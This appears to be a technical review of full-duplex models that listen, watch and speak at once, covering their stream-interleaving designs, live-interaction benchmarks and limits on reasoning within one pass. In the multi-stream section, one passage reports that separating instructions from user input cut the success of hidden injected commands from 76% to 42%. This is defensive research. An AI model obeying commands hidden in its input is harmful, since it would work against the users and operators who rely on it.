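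This design has no marker for whose turn it is to speak. If the user starts talking over Moshi, the user's eight tokens change, and the model has learned from conversations how people tend to respond when that happens. The delay is at least 160 milliseconds, because the model needs one frame to listen and the seven acoustic tokens come one frame after the first token, but in practice it is about 200 milliseconds.

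The text stream greatly improved the quality of Moshi's speech. As *TurnGuide* (2025) explains, each text token goes in the frame in which Moshi says the word, and padding fills the other frames. At three or four text tokens per second, more than two thirds of the frames in the text stream contain only padding. The same design can also read text aloud if the sound comes a few seconds after the text, or transcribe speech if the text comes after the sound.

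Suitable training data was scarce because most recordings mix all the voices on one track. Kyutai's slides, *Moshi*, describe using diarization software, which works out who is speaking when, to simulate separate tracks. The lab also generated 20,000 hours of artificial conversation, using its own language model to write the scripts and its own speech model to voice them.

Later projects have added parallel streams to models that weren't designed for them. *CharDuplex* (2026) converts GLM-4-Voice, a turn-based speech model, to run two continuous streams. The model writes the text of its whole reply without matching it to the speech word by word, then outputs padding until the speech catches up. If the user interrupts, it outputs an end token that stops the speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to a text model and trains a separate "talker"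 to turn the model's text into Mimi's sound tokens.

### Interleaving by time slice

Moshi combines its streams at each position in the sequence. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, gives every token its own position and lets the streams take turns very quickly. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, compare this to time-division multiplexing, which telephone companies used to carry many calls on one line. For each one-second slice, k, the sequence contains a group

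g_k = [v_k; a_k; o_k]

where v_k holds the image tokens, a_k the sound tokens and o_k the output. An image encoder first produces 1,024 tokens for a small frame, and another component compresses them to 64. Sound takes ten tokens per second. The output is either a few text tokens or a single "listen" token, which means that the model says nothing in this slice. Because the output comes last in each group, it can always depend on the newest sights and sounds.

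The model processes a user's request like any other sound in the room. It decides in every slice whether to speak, so it can offer a reminder or comment on something it sees without waiting for a question.

The core network, Qwen3-8B, generates only text, at about three or four tokens per second. A decoder with roughly 0.3 billion parameters turns the text into about 25 speech tokens per second, and another network turns those into sound. If the core generated the speech tokens, it would have to run several times as often, and it is much larger than the decoder.

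Text can easily run ahead of speech, though. If the model keeps writing in one second what takes 1.3 seconds to say, the user will soon hear comments about things that happened a while ago. Cui and colleagues therefore assigned each word in the training data to the slice in which the speaker started saying it. The model learns to write less when its speech has fallen behind. Speech for the last few text tokens in a slice is delayed until the next slice, because a word's pronunciation can depend on the word after it. For example, "the" sounds different before "apple" than before "car".

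TML-Interaction-Small, which Thinking Machines Lab announced in May 2026, also interleaves its streams but uses slices of 200 milliseconds. Its input layers are unusually light, with no large pretrained encoder for sound or video. Sound enters as a coarse record of how loud each frequency range is, and video as patches of 40 by 40 pixels. A small network turns each patch into a vector. The core is a mixture-of-experts transformer with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The lab trained the core from scratch together with the input and output layers.

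The lab's reason is the "bitter lesson": it expects that general models that learn to interact will outperform hand-built components such as voice-activity detectors. If this is right, it is an argument against the software around a model, not against the transformer. The lab hasn't published a comparison with an adapted text model, so it isn't clear how much training from scratch helped, though MiniCPM-o and Moshi show that it isn't strictly necessary.

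*F-Actor* (2026) objects that interleaving lengthens sequences and ties the model's reactions to slice length, which is awkward for interruptions and for short signals like "mm-hm". This criticism is fair for one-second slices but weaker for 200-millisecond slices, which are about as long as the average gap between a question and its answer in human conversation.

### Aligned slots and separate components

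Aero Realtime, which has 4 billion parameters, takes in sound and video but outputs only text. It divides time into slots of about 80 milliseconds, and each slot produces exactly one token, either a piece of text or silence. The input to the core network for slot t is

e_t = z_t + E(y_(t−1))

where z_t is the vector for the latest sound and E(y_(t−1)) is the vector for the token that the model produced in the previous slot. Adding them, as Moshi does, means that listening and writing share one position. Image tokens have positions of their own, between the slots, according to when the camera captured them.

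With one token per slot, the model can't produce more than 12.5 tokens per second. This is plenty for speech, but a 500-token program would take at least 40 seconds. Adapting an existing model took fairly little compute. Zhang, Huang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a turn-based model for images and text, and finished both stages of training within a day on 32 GPUs.

*SALMONN-omni* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the input out of the language model's own sequence. It connects a continuously running speech encoder, a language model and a speech synthesiser. In each block of time, the encoder processes a fixed length of sound and the language model produces a fixed number of tokens. Extra cross-attention layers give the language model access to the encoder's vectors. These layers work like ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the language model and the keys and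 values come from the encoder. The language model's vectors go directly to the synthesiser, without being converted to text.

A system that listens while it speaks also hears its own voice. In one demonstration, Yu and colleagues had trained SALMONN-omni to stop when the user said "Yes", then asked it to read aloud a sentence containing "Yes". It read the word without stopping, but stopped when the user said it. In another, it stopped reading out a list of animals when the user chose "Dog", but ignored "Bed". These are selected examples from simulated conversations, so they show that the model can do this, but not how reliably.

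Both teams found silence hard to teach. If a model should speak in one slot out of 20, it can be right 95% of the time by never speaking. Aero Realtime stayed almost entirely silent when it was trained on every silent slot. Ignoring a random 95% of the silent slots when computing the loss fixed this by making the rarer words count for more.

Yu and colleagues worried that repeating a silence token would damage the language model's other predictions, so during silence they let their model predict any token except the one that starts speech. For that token, they multiply the usual loss, −ln p, by a negative number, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. Training lowers the total loss, so this pushes p down instead of up. They do the same with the token that ends speech when the model is speaking and should continue.

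### Two seconds, token by token

Suppose MiniCPM-o 4.5 is describing a room. During the first second, the camera shows a glass on a table and nobody else speaks. At 1.2 seconds, the glass breaks on the floor and the user says "Wait, stop!" OpenBMB's *Duplex Mode Details* gives the order in which the software feeds tokens to the network. If each word counts as one token, and leaving out a few formatting tokens, the sequence is:

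| Position | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker for a new slice | Software |
| 2–65 | Image: the glass on the table | Camera |
| 66–75 | Sound from 0 to 1 s: no interruption | Microphone |
| 76–79 | "next", "to", "the", "lamp" | Model |
| 80 | Marker for the end of the output | Model |
| 81 | Marker for a new slice | Software |
| 82–145 | Image: broken glass on the floor | Camera |
| 146–155 | Sound from 1 to 2 s: a crash, then "Wait, stop!" | Microphone |
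| 156 | "Listen" token | Model |

The new image and the user's words come before position 156, so both can influence whether the model stops talking. Of the 156 tokens, 128 describe images, and the model produced only six.

The speech doesn't stop immediately, however. The software sends sound in pieces of about one second, so the interruption reaches the network at 2.0 seconds, 0.8 seconds after it began. Until then, the user hears "next to the lamp", which the model wrote at the end of the first second. With 200-millisecond slices, the start of the interruption would arrive at 1.4 seconds, and with 80-millisecond frames, at 1.28 seconds. The model would take longer than this to react in every case, because the network needs time to compute and the first 80 milliseconds of "Wait" could be the start of many words.

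### Speaking while writing code

If someone asks a voice assistant for a binary search in Python, hearing the code read aloud is almost useless. In *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Listen-Write-Speak, a system that can talk about the code while displaying it. The system divides the conversation into one-second slices. While it is answering, each slice contains the latest sound, then a few words to say, then a longer piece of text to show. Speech synthesis starts as soon as the spoken words are ready, so the user hears them while the model is still writing the text.

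When a user asked for a summary of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model wrote notes on the screen while listening. Over the next 13 slices, it spoke one sentence about the novel and wrote three. The team kept the design of the core network, added marker tokens to separate speech from writing, and trained the model on 500,000 examples of the new format.

The same network produces the speech and the writing and can attend to everything it has already produced in both. This should help the two agree, but they sometimes differ. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the spoken answer factually consistent with the written one in 589 of 636 cases. Speech and writing also share the network's passes each second, which leaves less time for difficult reasoning.

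Su and colleagues avoid this sharing with models that produce one token for every stream in each forward pass. They describe a user who is typing about mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. The model's thinking stream identifies the toxic gas while the user is still typing, and its answer stream interrupts with "STOP". Producing several tokens per pass adds little time, because the chip spends much of each pass loading the network's weights from memory, and it loads them only once for all the streams.

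One 27-billion-parameter model had ten streams: one for input, one for the answer and eight for thinking. It was trained on only 3,864 artificial conversations. In separate experiments, keeping instructions and user input in different streams made models harder to manipulate. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, commands hidden in the input succeeded 42% of the time, down from 76%.

### Can any set of streams fit in one sequence?

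Interleaving suggests a general argument. Suppose stream i has r_i tokens per second. Cut time into slices, put the tokens within each slice in a fixed order, label every token with its stream, and join the slices together. The result is one sequence with

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

tokens per second. Every camera, microphone and motor sends or receives data at a finite rate, so any combination of them fits.

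The transformer's design allows it to process such a sequence. Su and colleagues point out that attention works on sets of tokens. Order matters only because the network adds information about position and uses a mask to hide later tokens. Placing streams end to end or interleaving them therefore gives the same connections between tokens, as long as the positions and the mask stay the same. This is a strong argument against the idea that parallel senses require a core network with parallel parts.

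But the argument shows only that the sequence exists. The network also has to process it in time. For slices of length Δ, live operation requires

(time to read the new tokens) + (number of output passes) × (time per pass) ≤ Δ

Suppose, for illustration, that one pass takes 20 milliseconds. Moshi's 12.5 passes per second would then take 250 milliseconds. Producing the 100 sound tokens in each second of speech one at a time would take two seconds, so the model would fall further and further behind. If an event occurs just after a slice begins, the network can't read it until the slice ends, almost Δ later, and then needs time to compute a response. Shorter slices reduce the first delay but leave less time and less new information for each decision. Cui and colleagues chose one-second slices because their model did much worse with shorter ones.

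Input tokens are faster to process than output tokens because the network can read a whole slice in one pass. They still add up, especially for video. At 64 tokens per image, one frame per second adds 64 tokens each second and 25 frames per second add 1,600, and the model may have to keep all of them in its cache during a long session. With fewer frames, the model misses more of what happens. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so a model that receives one image per second might not get any image of the glass in the air.

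The time limit also makes scaling harder, since larger networks take longer per pass on the same hardware. Thinking Machines Lab says that its larger models are still too slow for live use. Faster chips or a core network that does less computation per token would help.

Better software can also make a model fast enough for live use. On one consumer graphics card, a compressed version of MiniCPM-o needed 1.26 seconds to process each second of interaction with the standard PyTorch software, so it couldn't keep up. With the team's own streaming software, it needed 0.21 seconds. Most serving software is designed for a long prompt followed by a long answer, and handles many tiny updates inefficiently. Thinking Machines Lab and the Aero Realtime team both addressed this by keeping the sequence open and adding only the newest tokens to the existing cache. Live use is still expensive to serve. OpenBMB's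 system, for example, reserves a worker for the entire conversation, including the silences.

None of these systems replaced the transformer. SALMONN-omni made the clearest change inside the language model, by adding cross-attention layers, and most of the other changes were to the data and the components around the core:

| System | Core network | Encoders | Output layers | Training data | Serving software |
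|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Existing text transformer, trained further | New codec, Mimi | Small Depth Transformer, then Mimi | Unlabelled audio, 20,000 hours of artificial dialogue | Own streaming code |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen3-8B, same design | Existing image and sound encoders, with compression | Speech decoder and sound generator | Millions of hours of speech, time-stamped web video, hand-made tasks | Own version of llama.cpp |
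| TML-Interaction-Small | Mixture-of-experts transformer, trained from scratch | Light input layers only | Text layer and sound generator | Mostly undisclosed | Persistent sessions, partly added to SGLang |
| Aero Realtime | Qwen3-VL-4B, same design | Existing image and sound encoders | Existing text layer plus a silence token | 103,000 artificial live questions, converted video data | Resumable requests in vLLM-Omni |
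| SALMONN-omni | Language model with added cross-attention | Streaming speech encoder | Streaming speech synthesiser | 70,000 hours of speech, artificial interruptions | Not described |
| Listen-Write-Speak | Qwen3-8B, same design | Existing sound encoder, frozen | Marker tokens, existing synthesiser | 500,000 examples with second-by-second notes | Separate threads for listening, writing and speech |

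## How well do models that listen, watch and speak at once perform?

Full-duplex models handle the timing of a conversation much better than turn-based ones. But every model researchers have tested does badly when it has to watch a scene and speak only when something happens.

### Interruptions and background speech

FD-bench, or Full-Duplex-Bench, tests how a voice model handles messy conversation. Version 1.5 plays recorded speech to the model in four situations: the user interrupts, the user says something like "mm-hm", the user talks to someone else, or other people talk in the background. The model should normally stop and respond only when the user interrupts, so a model that stops at every sound will do badly on the other three.

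Thinking Machines Lab compared its full-duplex model, TML-Interaction-Small, which works in 200-millisecond slices, to turn-based voice models from OpenAI and Google. The turn-based models have settings for how much they reason before answering, from "minimal" to "high" or "xhigh".

| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal | GPT-realtime-2.0, xhigh | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high |
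|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1.5 | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |
| Delay before answering (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s | 0.94 s |
| Spoken tasks with tools (FD-bench v3) | 68.0%, with background model | 52.0% | 58.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Spoken instructions (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% | 36.1% |
| Spoken reasoning (BigBench Audio) | 75.7%, or 96.5% with background model | 71.8% | 96.6% (on "high") | 71.3% | 96.6% |
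| Written instructions (IFEval) | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% | 56.1% |

The 31-point lead over GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) on FD-bench v1.5 is the best evidence for full-duplex design. Among the turn-based models, more reasoning raised GPT-realtime's score on that benchmark by one point and lowered Gemini's by almost nine. This makes sense if the weak part is the software that decides whose turn it is, because more reasoning by the model doesn't improve that software.

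The lead in speed is less impressive, because Gemini's fast setting took only 0.17 seconds longer to answer. A model therefore doesn't have to be full-duplex to respond quickly.

TML-Interaction-Small trails rival models' slower settings on most of the tests of reasoning and instruction-following, unless it can pass the question to its background model. It also does slightly worse than both rivals, even when they use their fast settings, on QIVD, a test in which a person does something on camera and asks a question about it aloud. A turn-based model can use the spoken question as its cue to answer, so watching continuously gives the full-duplex model little advantage.

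### Speaking on cue

Thinking Machines Lab also built two tests of things that turn-based systems can hardly do. In TimeSpeak, the model has to start talking at set times, for example to remind someone to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, it has to talk while the user is talking, for example to supply the right word each time a language learner slips into their native language. A language model grades the answers and gives credit only if both the meaning and the timing are right. The lab reports 64.7 on TimeSpeak and 81.7 on CueSpeak, against 4.3 and 2.9 for GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal). These scores show that the lab's model has these abilities, but the comparison favors it because the lab chose tasks that its rivals' software doesn't support.

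Three more tests, which the lab adapted from existing collections of videos, measure whether a model can respond to something it sees without a spoken prompt:

- In RepCount-A, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud, and its last number has to be within one of the true count. TML-Interaction-Small scored 35.4 and GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 1.3.
- In ProactiveVideoQA, it hears a question and then has to stay quiet until the video reveals the answer. It scored 33.5, but a model that never speaks gets 25.0.
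- In Charades, it says "start" when a person begins an action and "stop" when they finish. The score is the overlap between the model's interval and the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. If someone sweeps the floor from second 10 to second 20 and the model's interval runs from 12 to 22, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

According to the lab, no existing model could meaningfully do any of these three tasks. But its own model miscounts roughly two times out of three, and on ProactiveVideoQA it earns only about a ninth of the points available above the score for staying silent. It is much better at timing its speech in response to sound than to video.

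### Which models can people use?

TML-Interaction-Small came out as a research preview, but other companies have since put full-duplex models into ordinary products. Not all of them can see.

SeedRealtime, from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes in live video as well as sound. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) announced in August that the rollout was complete. The model runs in the chatbot app Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June, according to 钟's *字节SeedRealtime上线* (2026). In one demonstration, a user pours whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder, and the model points out, unprompted, that they need grinding first.

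ByteDance Seed published no benchmark scores for SeedRealtime, only a human evaluation in which the model had half as many problems with conversational pacing as systems that chain separate models. The evidence is somewhat better for Seeduplex, the speech-only model ByteDance released in April. 钟 reports that it halved mistaken interruptions and raised call satisfaction by 8.34 percentage points in a trial with Doubao users.

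OpenAI presents GPT-Live-1 as a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, but doesn't claim that it also watches. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that the model has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July. OpenAI opened it to developers in September with the announcement *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, and GPT-Live-1.1 followed in November.

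Two more models appeared in the last week of November. One of them, Sage-Interaction, is an open model with 9 billion parameters that accepts live sound and video. A team backed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory built it on MiniCPM-o 4.5, and it needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Local Model Watch's *「Sage-Interaction」リアルタイム音声映像対話オムニモデル* (2026). The team reports a score of 80.73 on FD-bench v1.5, according to 杨's *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* (2026). That is slightly above the score of TML-Interaction-Small, which has about 30 times as many parameters. But Sage-Interaction takes 1.29 seconds to answer, three times as long. If it kept MiniCPM-o's one-second slices, they probably cause much of the delay.

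Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live is a speech model available to developers as a preview. 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) reports that it takes its turn correctly 99% of the time in smooth conversation and keeps talking through 97% of short acknowledgements. The article also reports that the model completes 58% of tasks on FD-bench v3, which requires tool use, the same as GPT-realtime-2.0 on its slowest setting.

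### Waiting for the right moment

The developers of these models have run most of the tests so far, and most tests are about conversation. Academic teams have run tests with longer scenes, and the results were much worse.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniInteract*, replayed 250 videos to four models at normal speed, with the user's questions on the soundtrack. The videos contain 1,430 moments at which a model should respond. Some follow a direct question. Others come later, when the video shows something the user asked about earlier, and sometimes the user asks an unrelated question in the meantime. In the monitoring videos, a single instruction calls for many responses, as when a model guides someone through a recipe. The score is

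F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP adds up the good responses, with less credit for late or incomplete ones. FP counts unwanted or poor output, and FN counts the moments the model missed.

| | Overall | Monitoring | Direct question | Waiting for an event | With a second question inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.368 | 0.015 | 0.337 | 0.607 | 0.599 |
| AURA | 0.363 | 0.052 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.596 |
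| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 0.344 | 0.028 | 0.553 | 0.121 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash Realtime | 0.323 | 0.023 | 0.524 | 0.108 | 0.379 |

Gemini and Qwen did best on direct questions, while MiniCPM-o, the full-duplex model, was about five times as good at waiting for an event. When asked a second question while waiting, Gemini failed to return to the first in 119 of 120 cases, compared with 55 for MiniCPM-o. AURA did almost as well as MiniCPM-o, although it is a video model that decides when to write text and uses separate software for speech recognition and output. Monitoring the scene continuously seems to matter more here than having speech built into the model.

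When a new question or event cut short an answer MiniCPM-o had started, the model kept talking past the cutoff 83% of the time, with an average overrun of ten seconds. Gemini overran 41% of the time, with an average overrun of 0.3 seconds, though it had usually said nothing at all. Full-duplex models receive input while they speak, but they still have to learn how to respond to an interruption.

Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Life*, tested whether models can help people in daily life. Of the 400 videos in this November benchmark, 290 contain at least one event that calls for help, such as a fall in a bathroom, and 555 such events occur in total. In the other 110 videos, the right response is silence throughout. A video counts as fully correct only if the model handles every event correctly and on time and says nothing unnecessary. Hong and colleagues tested twelve model configurations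 and four people. These are some of the results:

| | Videos fully correct | Events handled | Silent when no help was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.1% | 62.3% | 91.8% |
| MOSS-VL | 4.5% | 5.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.8% | 3.4% | 93.6% |
| Gander | 2.1% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 95.5% |
| JoyAI | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

The best score, 4.48%, is 13 videos out of 290. No model got a video fully right if it contained more than one event. JoyAI handled the most events, but it talked during every video that called for silence and gave prompt but wrong replies to three quarters of the events. It counted twelve coffees when a person put three on a tray.

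Gander, another descendant of MiniCPM-o 4.5, had the opposite problem and said almost nothing in Omni-Life. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Gander takes turns effectively in conversation, so effective turn-taking doesn't make a model good at watching for events and reporting them.

People got only 53% of the videos fully right, so the scoring is strict. Also, 277 of the videos were AI-generated, and the models saw only about one frame per second. Hong and colleagues didn't test SeedRealtime, GPT-Live or TML-Interaction-Small, any of which might do better. Still, the gap between 4% and 53% is too large for strict scoring to explain.

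### Do short time slices make a model less capable?

Responding in real time can also make a model worse at problems it could otherwise solve. Lu and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5 videos of mathematics problems. Its answers scored 0.68 for quality when it received the whole video first, and 0.35 when it had to listen, watch and answer as the video played.

The length of the time slices may be part of the reason. Before settling on one second, Cui and colleagues trained versions of MiniCPM-o with slices of different lengths. They also varied whether special tokens marked the boundaries between slices, and whether the model chose to listen or speak in a separate step before producing any words.

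| Slice | Boundaries marked | Separate choice to speak | Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Spoken questions (SDQA) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Yes | Yes | 0.98 | 3.56 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 s | Yes | No | 0.92 | 3.60 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 s | No | No | 0.96 | 3.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
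| 0.2 s | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 s | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

With the other choices fixed, the MMLU score fell from 0.65 at 1.0 second to 0.45 at 0.2 seconds and 0.32 at 0.1 seconds. MMLU questions have four options, so 0.32 isn't far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Cui and colleagues blame the short slices, each of which contains little new information and leaves little room for output. Shorter slices also require more choices between listening and speaking. A ten-second answer involves 10 choices with one-second slices and 100 with 0.1-second slices. If each choice had a 1% chance of being wrong and one mistake spoiled the answer, 90% of answers would be free of mistakes with the longer slices and 37% with the shorter ones. The 1% error rate is invented, but the example shows how a model could score lower on knowledge tests without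 having lost any knowledge.

Short slices may not inherently cause this loss. With one-second slices, removing the boundary markers and the separate choice to speak also lowered MMLU to 0.45, as much as switching to 0.2-second slices did. The format therefore matters a lot, and a better one might recover some of the loss. The 0.1-second version also beat the 0.2-second version on open-ended answers and spoken questions, which is odd if shorter slices always hurt performance. Perhaps the training of the 0.2-second version went badly.

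TML-Interaction-Small scores 82.1% on a spoken version of IFEval using 0.2-second slices, so a transformer can work well with slices that short. Such short slices might still hurt performance, and comparing the model with MiniCPM-o doesn't show whether they do, because the two differ in almost everything else. TML-Interaction-Small is much larger and was trained on slices from the start, while MiniCPM-o's core was first trained on text without sounds and images between the words. MiniCPM-o scored only 0.29 on IFEval even with one-second slices, so slice length can't explain most of the gap. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published results for its model with longer slices, and it might do even better with them.

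Settling this would require training the same model at several sizes, with several slice lengths at each size. If the loss in performance from shorter slices shrank as the models grew, scaling would solve the problem. If the loss stayed the same, it would suggest that even large models perform worse when they react quickly, at least with this way of interleaving.

### Is the core network to blame?

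Some of the experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that models do poorly in *Omni-Life* because they often don't start speaking when they should. This is a narrower problem than transformers being bad at following live events, which could also explain the results.

Gemini 3.8 Live correctly answered 78% of multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say in these videos, but handled only 3.4% of the events live. Choosing from a list is easier than coming up with a response, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But when Hong and colleagues sent Gemini a text reminder of its task every five seconds, the share of events it handled rose to 20.5%. The network and the video were the same, so Gemini could evidently recognise many of the events it had not responded to before.

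The reminders also made it talk too much. Its unwanted remarks rose from 0.57 to 5.16 for each minute it should have been silent. The reminders didn't help every model. MiniCPM-o peaked at 5.4%, and Qwen3.5 Flash didn't improve at all. Reminders are therefore a poor fix, but their effect shows that some of the failures come from how the system prompts the model to act.

Slow responses explain little of the gap. MOSS-VL once missed the time limit by more than two seconds when announcing that a lift door had opened, but such cases were rare. Allowing ten extra seconds for every response added at most six percentage points to the share of events handled. A faster core network alone would therefore probably not fix much, although rescoring old answers isn't quite the same as testing a faster model.

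None of these benchmarks gives much reason to replace the transformer. MiniCPM-o 4.5 and TML-Interaction-Small both have transformer cores, and they beat turn-based systems at the tasks full-duplex models are built for, which suggests that new inputs, outputs and training were enough for a large improvement. The models' main weakness is choosing when to speak. Better training examples could plausibly fix that, and a different core network would need them too. The loss from short slices is the result most likely to become an objection to the transformer itself, but so far only one team has shown it, in an experiment with one small model.

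## Does a model that must respond at once have time to think?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fast models to struggle with hard problems. A single forward pass can do only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, and a live model has time for only a few passes before the user expects a response.

### What one pass can't do

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. Ana and Ben swap rooms, then Ben and Cem swap. Ana is now in room 2, Ben in room 3 and Cem in room 1. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, Ana ends up in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cem in room 2. A model therefore has to combine the swaps in order and can't find the answer just by counting them. Researchers call this state tracking, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) gives following chess moves and evaluating Python code as other examples.

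Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and checks the count against a threshold. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits are a natural comparison because a transformer also processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

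Tracking five people through any number of swaps is probably outside TC⁰, though this depends on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹. With two people, a circuit only needs to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four people, so in principle a transformer could follow the three-cup game described earlier at any length. Five is the smallest number with no known shortcut.

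The theorem makes a few assumptions:

- The numbers inside the network can have only about as many bits as the logarithm of the input length, or a fixed multiple of that. This is generous if anything, since real models use a fixed number of bits, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.
- The network answers without reading back its own output, which rules out reasoning tokens.
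- The answer has to be exactly right on every input, including arbitrarily long ones. A transformer may still solve the problem perfectly up to some length.

That length could be very large. A network can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. This reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. A million swaps take 20 rounds. If each round needed two layers, a 40-layer network could handle the million. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that transformers trained on this kind of problem learn one of two methods, both of which resemble this pairing.

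Without such training, models do much worse than the theorem allows. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave the model Qwen3.8-27B two rearrangements of five items and asked for the combined result. Without written reasoning, it was right 3 times out of 100 and usually just repeated the latest rearrangement. Two steps should fit easily into a network as deep as this one, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure, and Lee warns against using it to do so. More likely, the model had never learned to combine rearrangements in a single pass.

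Models don't need a new design to get better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI researchers reported in November 2026 that this ability improves with better pretraining.

A new core network might not remove the limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows that state-space models, the best-known networks with a fixed-size memory, can't solve the five-person problem at every length either. Older recurrent networks can, because they update their memory one token at a time, but they are slow to train because each update depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If they are right, a replacement could overcome the limits of a single pass only by giving up some of the parallelism that made transformers practical to scale.

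### Why writing things down helps

In the cup game, a model can get around the limit by writing down the result of each swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that the network's depth limits how many consecutive computations a model can do without written steps, while T written steps let it do on the order of T.

The number of steps has to grow with the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), letting it grow only with the logarithm of the input length adds little to what a transformer can do. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do every task that a machine with fixed memory can do in one pass over the input, including tracking five people. The result shows that such transformers exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

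Training does seem to produce something close. Qwen3.8-27B solved 96 of the 100 two-step problems when Lee let it write out its reasoning. It made no mistakes at 8, 16 or 32 steps and got 24 of 25 final answers right at 64. At 256 steps, it followed the whole sequence correctly in only one of four attempts. It wrote roughly 240 tokens per step, so even this simple bookkeeping took many passes.

### How much thinking fits into a pause?

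Lee also gave ten models documents listing up to 1,000 room swaps among five people. Three of the models solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone, and four solved none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the three. It wrote about 200 tokens per second, while a live model that runs once per 80-millisecond frame, like Moshi, gets 12.5 passes per second:

| Swaps | Reasoning tokens (median) | Time at 12.5 per second | Time at 200 per second |
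|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 300 | 9,037 | 12 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 37 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Running 12.5 passes a second is a design choice. If a pass takes five milliseconds, 16 of them fit into an 80-millisecond frame, and the model could use most of them to think. But even at that speed, a model that replies after 0.4 seconds, as TML-Interaction-Small does, has time for only 80 tokens. Faster chips would help with the easier problems, but they won't fit 27,661 tokens into a conversational pause any time soon.

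People can't follow 1,000 swaps in 0.4 seconds either, so they ask for a minute. It seems fair to expect a live model to do the same, keep the conversation going while it works, and stop the work if the user changes the question.

The best solution for this task was to give part of the work to a conventional program instead of having the model think more. Lee had Sonnet only list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and a short program combined them. The median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, and the answers were still all correct. A program can take over the dependent steps whenever somebody knows the rule for combining them, but most hard questions have no known rule.

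### Is voice the problem?

The best-known measurement of what live speech costs is from September 2025, and the models in it are now out of date. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, rewrote 2,931 questions from existing text benchmarks so that they could be spoken aloud. They called the resulting test VERA. The maths questions come from the AIME, an American competition for school students. Some of the results were:

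| | Maths | Factual questions | Average of five subjects | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text, low effort | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 s |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 s |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 s |
| GPT-5 with a separate narrator | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 s |

The voice model GPT-realtime scored 69 percentage points below GPT-5 in maths but only 21 points below it on factual questions, as one would expect if it mainly lacked steps of computation. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between reasoning and speech, since a model can revise its reasoning but not what it has already said.

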